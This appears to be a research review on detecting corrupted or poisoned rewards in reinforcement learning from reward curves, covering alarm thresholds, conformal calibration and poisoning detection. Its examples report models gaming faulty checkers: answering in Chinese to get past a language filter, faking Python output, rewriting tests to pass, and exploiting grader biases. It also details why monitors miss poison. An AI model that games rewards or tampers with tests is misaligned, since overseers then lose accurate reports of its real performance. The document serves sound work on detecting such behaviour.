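The study does not report a false-positive rate for these environments, but we can estimate it from the make-up of the test set. There were about 459 hacked episodes, and the detectors caught about 375 of them. These correct detections were 78.4% of all flags, so there were about 479 flags, of which about 103 were false. The other 1,697 episodes were clean, which makes the false-positive rate about 6.1%. Akter and colleagues report a rate of 6.2% for a separate test on language models.

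A precision of 78% is possible only because more than a fifth of the test episodes were hacked. The next table keeps recall and the false-positive rate fixed and makes the bad cases rarer. In an earlier version of the study, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) estimate that a higher threshold would raise precision to 85–90% and lower recall to 65–70%. The table's last column uses this stricter setting, with the most favourable precision, 90%, and a recall of 65%, which together imply a false-positive rate of about 2%.

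| Share of cases that are bad | Precision, standard setting | Precision, stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| 21.3% (as tested) | 78% | 90% |
| 5% | 41% | 64% |
| 2% | 21% | 40% |
| 1% | 12% | 25% |
| 0.25% | 3% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

If these rates carried over to the 2,000 environments, the standard setting would catch about four of the five poisoned ones and raise about 120 false alarms. The stricter setting would catch about three and raise about 40.

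These rates may not apply to reward-curve alarms. The test classified single episodes as hacked or clean, whereas a reward-curve alarm flags a task based on its reward history over many training steps. Some of the six detectors also compared the reward with a separate measure of the designer's actual goal, such as whether the game was completed. A developer with a suspect checker usually has no such measure.

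Two of the six detectors used rules much like the simple alarms. One flagged scores far outside the usual range, using the median absolute deviation or a similar measure. The other looked for anomalies in the reward, including sudden changes of more than three standard deviations, and set its threshold at the 90th percentile of the training scores. That threshold flags about a tenth of the training data even if nothing is wrong with it. When Shihab and colleagues removed these detectors one at a time, overall precision fell only slightly, from 78.4% to 76.8% without the first and to 77.6% without the second. They also tried a single threshold on a ratio as a naive alternative to the whole system. It had 42.3% precision and 65.1% recall, which works out to a false-positive rate of about 24%, or roughly 480 false alarms in a pool of 1,995 clean environments.

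## Do corrupted rewards produce curves that clean tasks do not?

The example with 2,000 environments assumed that poisoned environments jump by the same amount as clean ones. Real corrupted rewards might produce a distinctive curve, and an alarm tuned to that curve would raise fewer false alarms. The published examples come from checkers with accidental faults or faults that researchers added for an experiment, and poisoned environments may behave differently. In these examples, the checker's reward curve usually looks like the curve from some kind of clean task. The clearest signs of trouble are in the model's true performance, which a developer with a suspect checker usually can't see.

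### Sums with a faulty checker

Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums of several decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because they could measure true performance on this task at every step. Training ran for 500 steps, with 64 new sums per step and four rollouts per sum. A checker with a known fault provided the rewards, while an exact checker recorded true accuracy. When the rewards had no fault, accuracy rose from about 0.2 to about 0.9.

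Some faults were random, so the checker accepted 20% or 50% of wrong answers, or rejected 20% or 50% of correct ones, whatever the answer looked like. Other faults were systematic, so the model could learn to exploit or avoid them. For example, one checker accepted any answer within 10% of the correct value, and another accepted any response containing the word "Certainly".

The faults affected true accuracy in three ways. Random errors and systematic rejections mostly caused a delay, in which accuracy rose more slowly but ended fairly close to the clean result. Accepting near misses, or any response with "Certainly", caused a plateau well below the clean result. Accepting any response with "python" caused a collapse to almost zero, as the models wrote imitation Python programs and made up the output rather than just adding the word to their usual working.

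The most extreme delay came from a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. At first the models earned almost no reward. Then Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the sums. The checker's reward must have risen from near zero once each model found a way around the rule, much as it does on a hard clean task.

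The main results held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but they depended on the kind of model. A small instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the fault involving that word did not affect it. Accepting near misses had only stalled the two base models, but it made the instruction-tuned model's accuracy collapse at every tolerance except the smallest.

### What a monitor would see

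The delays, plateaus and collapses are in true accuracy, but a monitor sees the checker's reward. The accuracies below come from a test on 500 new sums. The last column is an estimate from the accuracies and error rates. For the two trigger words, it assumes that the trained model used the word almost every time.

| Fault in the checker | True accuracy, Qwen | True accuracy, OLMo | Checker's final reward, OLMo |
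|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 94% | 0.94 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82% | 87% | 0.94 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84% | 80% | 0.40 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85% | 93% | about 0.93 |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69% | 54% | close to 1 |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64% | 54% | probably close to 1 |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 1% | 2% | probably close to 1 |

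A developer who saw only the last column would probably investigate the third row, where the model had learned the task fairly well, while the worst fault would look like a mastered task.

The speed of the rise doesn't clearly distinguish these faults from clean learning either. The checker that accepted near misses was rewarding almost every rollout by about step 50. In the clean multiplication runs, the smaller model passed 90% accuracy on 3-digit problems within 100 steps.

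The checker's reward also does not show how much damage a fault has done. Egashira and colleagues tested a variation in which the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. It was stricter at the start than a checker that accepted them on both sides, but it led to lower true accuracy. By the end, both checkers accepted nearly every answer.

### Why a delay looks like difficulty

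Suppose a checker makes random errors. It accepts a correct answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability f. Rad and colleagues showed that the model improves if a is greater than f and gets worse if a is smaller. In the one-logit model with the basic policy gradient, the true pass rate p grows at the rate

dp/dt = (a − f) · p²(1 − p)²

If the checker rejects half of the correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, learning takes twice as long, but the curve has the same shape as the clean one.

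The developer doesn't see p, however. If f is zero, the visible reward is v = a·p, and it grows at the rate

dv/dt = v²(1 − v/a)²

On a clean task the rate is v²(1 − v)², which is almost equal to the rate with a faulty checker while v is small. A task with a true pass rate of 0.01 and a checker that rejects half of the correct answers therefore starts out on the same curve as a clean task with a pass rate of 0.005. The same is true under GRPO, because its normalisation uses only the checker's rewards. The curves separate near the top, where the curve with the faulty checker levels off at one half.

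A checker that randomly accepts a fraction f of wrong answers instead puts a floor under the reward, which can't stay below f for long. If f is 0.2, the reward on a task that the model never solves would hover around 0.2. Guessing on a clean multiple-choice question with five options gives the same floor, so a floor is suspicious only on a task where guessing should almost never work, such as a long sum.

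### Wrong answer keys

A checker can also work correctly but have the wrong reference answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* that in RLVR, a wrong reference answer affects the model only if the model sometimes gives that answer. If the model never does, every rollout fails and the reward stays at zero, as on a clean task that the model cannot solve. If it does, training reinforces the wrong answer, and the reward can rise as if the model were learning the task.

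In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong answer keys. Accuracy was measured by whether the model's most common answer to each problem was truly correct. Early in training, accuracy rose at a similar pace on problems with right and wrong keys, probably because skills learned from the problems with right keys carried over to the others. Later, accuracy on the problems with wrong keys fell behind. A monitor could not plot either curve, because doing so requires the right keys.

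Researchers disagree about how much lasting harm wrong keys do. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that models trained on noisy data did worse across three benchmarks than models trained on clean data, and that five proposed improvements to the algorithm didn't help. On AIME problems, accuracy showed signs of collapse after 400 steps. These results also measure true accuracy on separate problems, so the training reward may not have fallen.

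### Flaws that a model finds partway through training

Corrupted rewards come closest to producing a plateau followed by a jump when a model starts honestly and later discovers a flaw in the reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles as two files, one for the solution and one containing the test. The models could edit both files, so they could pass by rewriting the test. Six of the eight models never did this and got better at the puzzles instead.

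Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which cheated. Several models that had previously trained without cheating learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two reached cheating rates of 80–90% during training. In some runs, true performance had levelled off before cheating took over. The same flawed environment can thus produce an ordinary curve with one model and a corrupted one with another, so an alarm's detection rate on one model may not hold for another.

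The checker's reward can also keep climbing smoothly as the model shifts from honest solutions to cheating. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the checker's pass rate climbed to 0.86, which would not look unusual in a clean run, while the true pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Between the honest phase and open cheating, the model increasingly wrote solutions that passed the checker but only partly met the stricter standard.

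*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides the most detailed timings. In its training environment, CHERRL, a language model grades each response against a list of criteria. A second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response has a chosen feature, which can be certain words, a warm closing phrase, self-praise, or a particular format. The study trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four rewarded features on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions). Responses are scored on a scale rather than as pass or fail, so the curves are only a rough guide to RLVR.

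The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The table gives the reference onset of each, and the range shows how the onset varies with the study's two thresholds. The last column is an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature was more common in good responses than in others during the first 60 steps.

| Tasks and bias | Onset step | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
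| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

Exploitation tended to start early when the feature often appeared in good responses, since ordinary learning then reinforced it too. There were only six runs, but the pattern suggests that the earliest exploitation happens alongside real progress, which would make it harder to detect from the reward. The step at which the reward jumps does not distinguish hacking from clean learning, because clean tasks can also improve suddenly anywhere from the first few dozen steps to several hundred, and *SimHack* found that the onset of hacking varies with the training recipe and chance.

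After onset, exploitation usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. In the HealthBench run with favoured words, it went from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111. If this held for all responses, the bonus alone would have raised the average score by 0.2 in 18 steps. That rise is sharp but much smaller than the clean HAS and BouncingSim jumps. The format run was the exception, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. Qwen3-4B produced the format only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

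The two runs without hacking were VerInstruct with the tone bias and HealthBench with the format bias. In both, the biased and clean scores stayed close throughout, perhaps because the biased features were too rare for the model to discover in the time available. Both environments had a corrupted reward, but the curves showed little that an alarm could detect.

### Finding the onset in a log

The CHERRL study also tested whether detectors could locate the six onsets from training logs without access to the clean score or the bonus. The last column gives the total distance between each detector's estimates and the onsets in the table above.

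| Detector | Runs missed | Total error on detected runs, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent, two versions | 0 | 120 and 167 |
| General coding agents, four versions | 0 | 198 to 420 |
| Simple monitor without scores | 3 | 217 |
| Simple monitor with scores | 3 | 300 |

The specialised agent is a language model with tools for sampling responses and running statistics. It compares early and late responses, guesses what the shortcut might be, measures how common it is at different steps, and narrows down when it began to spread. The two simple monitors read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, without remembering earlier steps. Both missed all three HealthBench runs. Seeing the score did not help the second monitor, which made larger errors than the first on the other runs.

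This is weak evidence against reward-curve alarms, because the simple monitor received only the scores of single responses, not the curve. It does suggest that the useful information came from comparing responses over time.

The appendices add no test on clean runs, so these results still measure only how well the detectors locate an onset. One coding agent placed the HealthBench self-praise onset at step 158, about 300 steps too early, because responses were getting longer. Another placed the VerInstruct format onset 180 steps too early because text formatting changed. Responses can also get longer or change format in clean training, so the same reasoning could easily cause false alarms there.

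### The same problem in supervised learning

Researchers who look for wrong labels in supervised training data have long faced a similar problem. Models tend to learn mislabelled examples late, but they also learn some correctly labelled examples late because those are hard.

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, recorded how much probability a language model gave to each example's label during training. When they flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of common-sense puzzles, the model gave the flipped labels low probability. A simple classifier based on the average probability separated flipped from clean examples perfectly in a balanced test.

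It did less well on natural errors. When two of the researchers relabelled a sample by hand, they found that 67% of the flagged examples in WinoGrande were mislabelled or ambiguous, and so were 76% of those in SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. The remaining quarter to a third were false alarms. Discarding such examples could hurt performance, because a model trained only on the hardest third of WinoGrande did better than one trained on a random third. A reward-curve alarm that performs perfectly on injected faults could also do less well on natural ones.

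In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) showed more directly how hard clean examples interfere. They mislabelled 10% of the images in several datasets and trained a network on half of each dataset until its predictions matched every label it was given. They then continued training on the other half and recorded how soon the network forgot each example from the first. The table gives each signal's AUROC for picking out the mislabelled examples.

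| Dataset | Time to learn | Time to forget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Imagenette (photographs) | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 0.70 | 0.87 |

Learning time identifies mislabelled images very well among digits, where almost every clean image is easy, but much less well among photographs. When Maini and colleagues mixed digits with photographs, the network learned many clean photographs as late as the mislabelled images. In the second stage of training, it forgot the mislabelled images much sooner than those photographs, probably because the new data contradicted their labels.

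Other summaries of the learning curve gave mixed results. The share of training during which the network classified an example correctly had an AUROC of 0.90 on both CIFAR datasets, far better than learning time. The number of times the network began misclassifying an example it had learned was a poor signal, with an AUROC of 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and worse than chance on digits. If this carries over to RLVR, an alarm should use the whole curve rather than onset time or reversals alone.

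Later work confirms that slow learning is ambiguous. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) found that some correctly labelled images keep a high loss because the model's confidence in them grows slowly, and used the trend in confidence to tell them apart from mislabelled ones. *Late Stopping* (2023), however, reported good results from training for longer and measuring how many epochs a model takes to classify an example correctly several times in a row.

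Signals that also compare the given label with the model's own prediction seem to do better. *LiLAW* (2025) compared methods on CIFAR-100 with half the labels wrong. The dataset cartography method had an AUROC of 0.50 after three epochs and 0.70 after ten. A method that compares the model's score for the given label with its score for the strongest alternative reached about 0.96 at both points. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a hard clean image and a mislabelled one could have almost identical uncertainty curves. The model's prediction usually kept differing from the wrong label, whereas on hard clean images it matched the label at some points and not at others.

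The comparison with RLVR is closest for wrong answer keys and for checkers that reject correct answers, since both can delay learning. It is of little use for checkers that accept wrong answers, because a model can learn to satisfy those very early.

### Which features might separate the two

Late onset, a sudden rise, early saturation and a permanent plateau at zero can all occur with either clean or corrupted rewards. A curve that levels off partway up is slightly better evidence of corruption, especially if many tasks with the same checker level off at the same point. But the cause could still be harmless, such as a model that often leaves out the required answer box.

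Checking some accepted answers by hand looks more promising. In the run where OLMo learned to give near misses, about 46% of its final answers were wrong and the checker accepted nearly all of them. A developer who checked ten accepted answers at random would have only about a 0.2% chance of finding no error. A better checker could replace the hand check. When Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker at one step in ten, it mostly repaired training in the runs that had stalled, but the faulty checker usually still ended up accepting almost everything. A developer comparing the two checkers' verdicts would therefore still have seen the gap.

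When a task's reward stays at zero, the model's rejected answers may help show whether the answer key is wrong. Wrong answers often vary on a hard clean task, but if the key is wrong, the model may increasingly settle on one answer that the checker rejects. Yang and colleagues replaced a key when the model's most common answer stayed the same over time and became more frequent. When half the keys had been corrupted with answers the model would never give, this method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 36.1% to 44.9%, about the same as training with only a tenth of the keys wrong. The method could still fail if the model settles on a wrong answer to a hard problem.

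A real skill should also carry over to fresh tasks with a different checker, as it did after the BouncingSim jump. In the CHERRL study, training on VerInstruct without a bias raised the score on a separate test of instruction following from 31.7 to 33.3, while the three models that exploited a bias scored between 23.7 and 27.3. The HealthBench results were less clear. Training without a bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, but two of the three models that exploited a bias also improved slightly, to 43.2 and 44.4. Without a clean run for comparison, a developer could have mistaken those two gains for ordinary progress.

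## Which thresholds keep their stated false-alarm rate?

Clean and corrupted rewards can produce similar curves, but a developer can still try to control how often an alarm fires on clean tasks. One approach is to set the threshold from the curves of clean tasks, without modeling how tasks learn. The developer first reduces each curve to one score, such as its largest rise over any 50 steps, with higher scores being more suspicious.

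### Ranking a curve among clean ones

A conformal p-value is based on a curve's rank among n reference curves that the developer knows to be clean:

p = (1 + number of reference curves with a score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 2 of 99 reference curves score at least as high as the new one, the new curve's p-value is 3/100. A developer who wants a false-positive rate of 1% flags every task with a p-value of 1% or less. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) sets out the guarantee that a clean task gets a p-value that low at most 1% of the time. This holds for any distribution of scores, so heavy tails and sudden jumps don't invalidate the method.

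With n reference curves, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 curves. With fewer, the alarm could never fire. Collecting that many is manageable for tasks but hard for whole environments, since a developer with 2,000 environments would have to verify about half of them.

The method also works when each task is checked repeatedly. If a task's score is its largest rise over the whole run, the threshold already accounts for the many chances a clean task has to look unusual, as long as the reference tasks appeared about as often as the new one.

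Ties are a bigger problem. Suppose the score is the largest change between two visits of eight rollouts each, and 2% of clean tasks go straight from 0/8 to 8/8. No task can score higher than that, so every p-value will be about 2% or more, and an alarm set at 0.1% will never fire. Averaging over several visits would break many of the ties.

The guarantee is also an average over all the reference sets the developer might have drawn. Bates and colleagues show that the true false-alarm rate varies from set to set, following a beta distribution. With 999 reference curves and a threshold of 0.1%, the true rate has about a 14% chance of being more than twice the stated one. The chance falls to 3% with 4,999 curves and 0.5% with 9,999.

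A developer who wants 90% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is at most 0.1% can get it by flagging only tasks that score above all of 2,302 reference curves. Bates and colleagues also describe an adjustment whose guarantee holds for every threshold at once. With 1,000 reference curves, it raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.1% to 0.46%, so an alarm at 0.1% would need about 4,600 curves.

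### When the reference curves come from another run

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that if the new task is clean, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This is plausible if the developer draws the reference tasks at random from the same pool and trains on them in the same run. It is much less plausible if the reference curves come from an earlier run.

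A new model can break exchangeability because it may find different tasks hard. For example, if only the new model can learn 5-digit multiplication, its legitimate progress would look extreme compared with reference curves from the old model. A new training recipe or a new mix of tasks can also break exchangeability, since both changed the reward curves of the HAS puzzles.

Using reference tasks from the current run avoids these problems but requires auditing about a thousand checkers. Without the audit, some reference tasks may be poisoned. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that this usually makes the test too cautious, because hidden outliers tend to have high scores. With 999 reference curves and a rate of 0.1%, one high-scoring poisoned task in the reference set hides every poisoned task that scores lower. Contamination can also raise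 the false-positive rate if the hidden outliers score lower than clean cases, which an attacker might arrange.

If only the mix of tasks has changed, the developer can reweight the old reference curves. Each curve's weight is its task type's share of the new pool divided by that type's share of the old pool. The p-value then uses sums of these weights instead of counts. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) tested this on particle physics data that contained no signal. The unweighted p-values clustered at small values, which would have caused false alarms, but the weighted ones were spread evenly.

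Weighting makes the shortage of reference curves worse, however. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reference tasks were hard, but 40% of the new pool is hard. Each hard task gets a weight of 4 and every other task gets a weight of 2/3. The new task's own weight counts too, so the smallest possible p-value for a hard task is

4 / (4 + 1,000) ≈ 0.4%

An alarm at 0.1% could therefore never flag a hard task unless the developer had about 4,000 reference curves.

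Weighting also can't correct for every change. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package for these tests, says that the old and new cases must overlap and that what counts as normal for a given kind of case must stay the same. A new model or recipe probably violates the second condition, because it may change how quickly tasks with the same initial pass rate are learned.

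### Extrapolating beyond the reference curves

Extreme value theory gives a way to set thresholds for events rarer than any in the reference data. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) uses it to set alarm thresholds for data streams.

Their method starts with about 1,000 values and sets a preliminary threshold t at the 98th percentile. It then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which the top 2% exceed t. This distribution has a scale σ and a shape γ, where γ is positive for heavy tails, zero for exponential ones and negative for tails that end at a fixed limit. If N of the n values exceed t, the alarm threshold for a false-positive rate of q is

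z = t + (σ/γ) · ((qn/N)^(−γ) − 1)

With 1,000 values, 20 of them above t, and a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the alarm threshold is 1.6σ above t if γ is −0.5, about 3σ above if γ is close to zero, and 6.9σ above if γ is 0.5. The threshold depends heavily on γ, which the developer has to estimate from the 20 values above t.

The theorem that justifies the fit describes the limit as t rises towards the top of the distribution, so it gives no exact guarantee for a finite sample. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) tested the fit with 1,000 to 10,000 reference values. The plain fit often set the threshold too low when the sample was small. Using the upper end of a confidence interval for the threshold instead mostly kept the stated rate, but often set the threshold higher than necessary. The most reliable way of computing that interval had numerical problems in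 up to 85% of trials when the target rate was 1 in 100,000 and the sample had 1,000 values.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, extrapolation may not need less data than a conformal p-value. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) also fits the top 2% of scores and requires at least 30 of them, so it needs at least 1,500 reference scores, while a conformal p-value needs 999. Extrapolation should need less data than a conformal p-value at lower rates, but there is less evidence at those rates. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), which monitors data streams for contamination, notes that extrapolation can in principle reach rates below one false alarm per reference set, but it tests only rates of 1% and 0.1%.

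### What jumps and a maximum reward do to the fit

Reward curves violate the theory's assumptions in several ways. A measured pass rate can take only a few values, and *Discrete Extremes* (2017) explains that the generalised Pareto approximation need not hold for discrete data. A negative γ allows for a maximum reward, but many tasks reach the maximum pass rate of exactly 1. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) shows that when a distribution has positive probability at its upper limit, the largest value in a sample has no useful limiting distribution. This includes the binomial distribution, which describes the number of passes in eight attempts at a constant pass rate. An environment's average reward takes many more values and rarely reaches exactly 1, so the approximation may work better for it.

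The mixture of quiet and jumping tasks is probably a bigger problem. Süveges and Davison (2010) warn in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* that people often fit peaks-over-threshold models as if all the data came from one source, even though several mechanisms may produce the rare events. Siffer and colleagues designed their method for data with a single peak.

For example, suppose 99.5% of clean tasks have rises that are normally distributed with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the other 0.5% jump by 0.6. The top 2% then contains three ordinary rises for every jump. The best-fitting distribution has to cover both groups, so its tail is very heavy (γ is about 1.4). The resulting threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate is a rise of about 1.1, but a pass rate can't rise by more than 1, so the alarm will never fire.

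If the reference data contain no jumps, the fit describes only ordinary rises and sets the threshold too low, at about 0.16. Every clean jump then triggers the alarm, and the false-positive rate is about 0.6%, six times the stated rate. This could easily happen if the developer calibrates on the early part of a run, when performance on the hard tasks is still flat.

Updating the threshold during training wouldn't help. The streaming method refits its distribution as new values arrive but leaves out any value it flags, so the jumps it flags on clean tasks would never affect its threshold. A second version, for drifting data, compares each value with a moving average that also leaves out flagged values. If a task jumped to mastery and stayed there, this version would flag it at every later visit.

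A standard check is to repeat the fit with several preliminary thresholds and see whether the shape stays roughly the same. In the example above, the shape would change drastically, because the top 2% is a mixture but the top 0.5% contains only jumps. The check can reveal a bad fit only if the reference data contain jumps.

### Separate thresholds for easy and hard tasks

A threshold with the right overall false-alarm rate may still flag hard tasks more often than others. Suppose 10% of clean tasks are hard and only these are learned in sudden jumps. An overall false-alarm rate of 0.1% then means 1% for hard tasks and zero for the rest. If one supplier provides mostly hard tasks, its tasks will trigger most of the false alarms.

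A developer can fix this by sorting tasks into groups with similar initial pass rates and ranking each new curve only against clean curves from its own group. The false-positive rate then holds within each group, and a change in the number of hard tasks no longer affects it. But every group needs its own reference curves. The table shows the total number of curves needed for a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

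| Number of groups | Curves needed for the alarm to fire at all | Curves needed for 90% confidence in each group's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 2,302 |
| 3 | 2,997 | 6,906 |
| 10 | 9,990 | 23,020 |

Published runs are too small for this. Chakma and colleagues tracked 1,023 prompts, just enough for a single group. Only 156 of those were labeled "unlearnable", so the smallest possible p-value in that group would be about 0.6%.

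The initial pass rate is also hard to measure. With only eight attempts each, tasks with pass rates of 0.01 and 0.001 will usually both show no successes and end up in the same group, although the harder task may take much longer to learn. The false-positive rate would still be correct for the group as a whole, but not for the hardest tasks in it.

A developer could borrow curves from neighbouring groups instead of separating the groups completely. Pasche and colleagues used a similar method to forecast high water on the river Aare in Bern, where floods are more common in late spring and summer. They divided the year into 24 blocks and set a threshold for each, giving the most weight to reference days from the same time of year and almost none to days from the opposite season. The thresholds kept their stated rates over 38 years of test data. A developer could similarly give more weight to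 curves with similar initial pass rates, though the guarantee would then be only approximate. Pasche and colleagues also left out all data after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed too much, and a new model could make old reward curves unusable too.

### Fewer false alarms but more missed poison

Suppose the calibration works perfectly, 2% of clean tasks jump, and the developer sets the false-positive rate at 0.1%. Then only the largest 5% of clean jumps can exceed the threshold, because 0.1% is 5% of 2%. If poisoned tasks always jump, and their jumps have the same distribution of sizes as clean ones, the threshold that prevents false alarms on the other 95% of clean jumps will also miss 95% of poisoned tasks.

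The table applies this to the pool of 2,000 environments with five poisoned ones.

| False-positive rate | Share of poison caught | Expected false alarms | Expected poisoned environments caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 40 | 5 | 11% |
| 1% | 50% | 20 | 2.5 | 11% |
| 0.5% | 25% | 10 | 1.25 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2 | 0.25 | 11% |

Precision stays the same because a stricter threshold removes clean and poisoned jumps in the same proportion. At 0.1%, the developer has only two false alarms to investigate, but only about a 23% chance of catching at least one of the five.

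A developer could instead limit the expected share of flags that are false, known as the false discovery rate. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of all m tasks from smallest to largest. It finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k/m times the chosen limit, and flags the first k tasks. With 2,000 tasks and a 10% limit, five poisoned environments would be flagged on their own only if each had a p-value of 0.025% or less, which requires at least 3,999 reference curves.

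*Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) shows that this constraint can be severe even when the score ranks every anomaly above every clean case. In simulations with 1,000 test cases, 1,000 reference cases and a 10% limit, the procedure caught all the anomalies when there were ten, but only 3% of them on average when there were five.

More reference curves would not rescue the alarm in the table, because its score can't separate poisoned jumps from clean ones. A condition that Hennhöfer and Preisach derive for very large samples implies that, to meet a 10% limit when 0.25% of environments are poisoned, a poisoned environment must be about 3,600 times as likely as a clean one to exceed the threshold. Here it is only 50 times as likely, since all the poisoned environments jump and 2% of the clean ones do. The procedure would usually flag nothing. (If the developer used weighted p-values,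 even the 10% limit would not be exact, as *Almost Controlled* (2026) proved, although a modified procedure can restore it.)

A better score could improve the trade-off, but it would have to work well at very low false-positive rates. In another simulation, where 5% of cases were anomalies, Hennhöfer and Preisach compared two scores with the same AUROC of 0.9. They detected about half the anomalies with one score and almost none with the other, because only the first gave many anomalies higher values than nearly all clean cases.

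### Calibrated thresholds on poisoned training data

*Insider Training*, a study from the research programme LASR Labs by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, tested calibrated thresholds against deliberate poisoning. It examined samples of training data before training began, so its detection rates may not carry over to reward curves. But it shows how calibration can fail in practice.

The poisoned prompts encouraged a model to talk about turkeys or the United Kingdom. One defence looked for words that were much more common in the suspect data than in a clean reference set. The other used numerical representations of meaning to find samples that resembled other suspect samples more than clean ones. The team tuned the thresholds on a separate calibration set to target a false-positive rate of 5% for the word test and 1% for the meaning test.

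| Poisoned prompts | Word test: caught | Word test: false positives | Meaning test: caught | Meaning test: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkeys | 32% | 1% | 68% | 1% |
| UK, written for the attack | 11% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| UK, chosen from existing data | 6% | 3% | 11% | 0% |

Both tests stayed within their targets, but in five of the six cases they missed at least two-thirds of the poison. Draganov and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to combine a consistently high detection rate with a low false-positive rate. They explain that unusual samples in a dataset are easy to notice, but it is harder to tell whether they are poisoned.

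They then applied the same defences to a different kind of clean dataset, made up of harmful requests that developers use to teach models to refuse. The reference and calibration sets contained ordinary instructions.

| Target false-positive rate | Meaning test: actual rate | Word test: actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 0% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| 10% | 13.6% | 77.6% |

The meaning test missed its target false-alarm rates by a few percentage points, but at the strictest setting it raised more than three times the intended number of false alarms. The word test flagged none of the clean prompts at a target of 1% and more than three-quarters of them at 10%, so its error at one setting was little help in predicting its error at another.

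## Which baselines predict when a clean task should rise?

A calibrated threshold shows whether a curve is unusual among clean curves. A developer could instead predict when each task should rise in the current run, and flag only tasks that rise much earlier or later than predicted. For example, a jump at step 400 would not be flagged if the prediction was step 350.

### Predicting the onset from the initial pass rate

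The simplest prediction uses the waiting-time formula, in which the wait depends on a task's initial pass rate, p0. The developer measures p0 for every task before training. The formula's units don't convert directly into training steps, so the developer has to set the scale from tasks that have already risen, then look for tasks far from the fitted line.

An experiment in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) gives a rough test. In each run, the company asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a different word. The rewarded word works like a task with a pass-or-fail checker, and the word's frequency before training is p0. The last two columns are calculated from the one-logit model's formulas, scaled to match the result for "midnight".

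| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps until half the stories had it | Predicted, GRPO with very large groups | Predicted, basic policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 33 | 56 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 41 | 83 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | just over 100 | 58 | 165 |

Rarer words took longer, and the GRPO formula predicted the time to within a factor of two in each case. The run for "Tuesday" ended at step 100 with the word in 47.7% of stories. Prime Intellect concludes that the relationship flattens below a frequency of about 1%, but it has little data in that range. All the published frequencies are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the team counted words in 640 stories and found "Tuesday" once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true frequency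 from about 0.004% to 0.9%.

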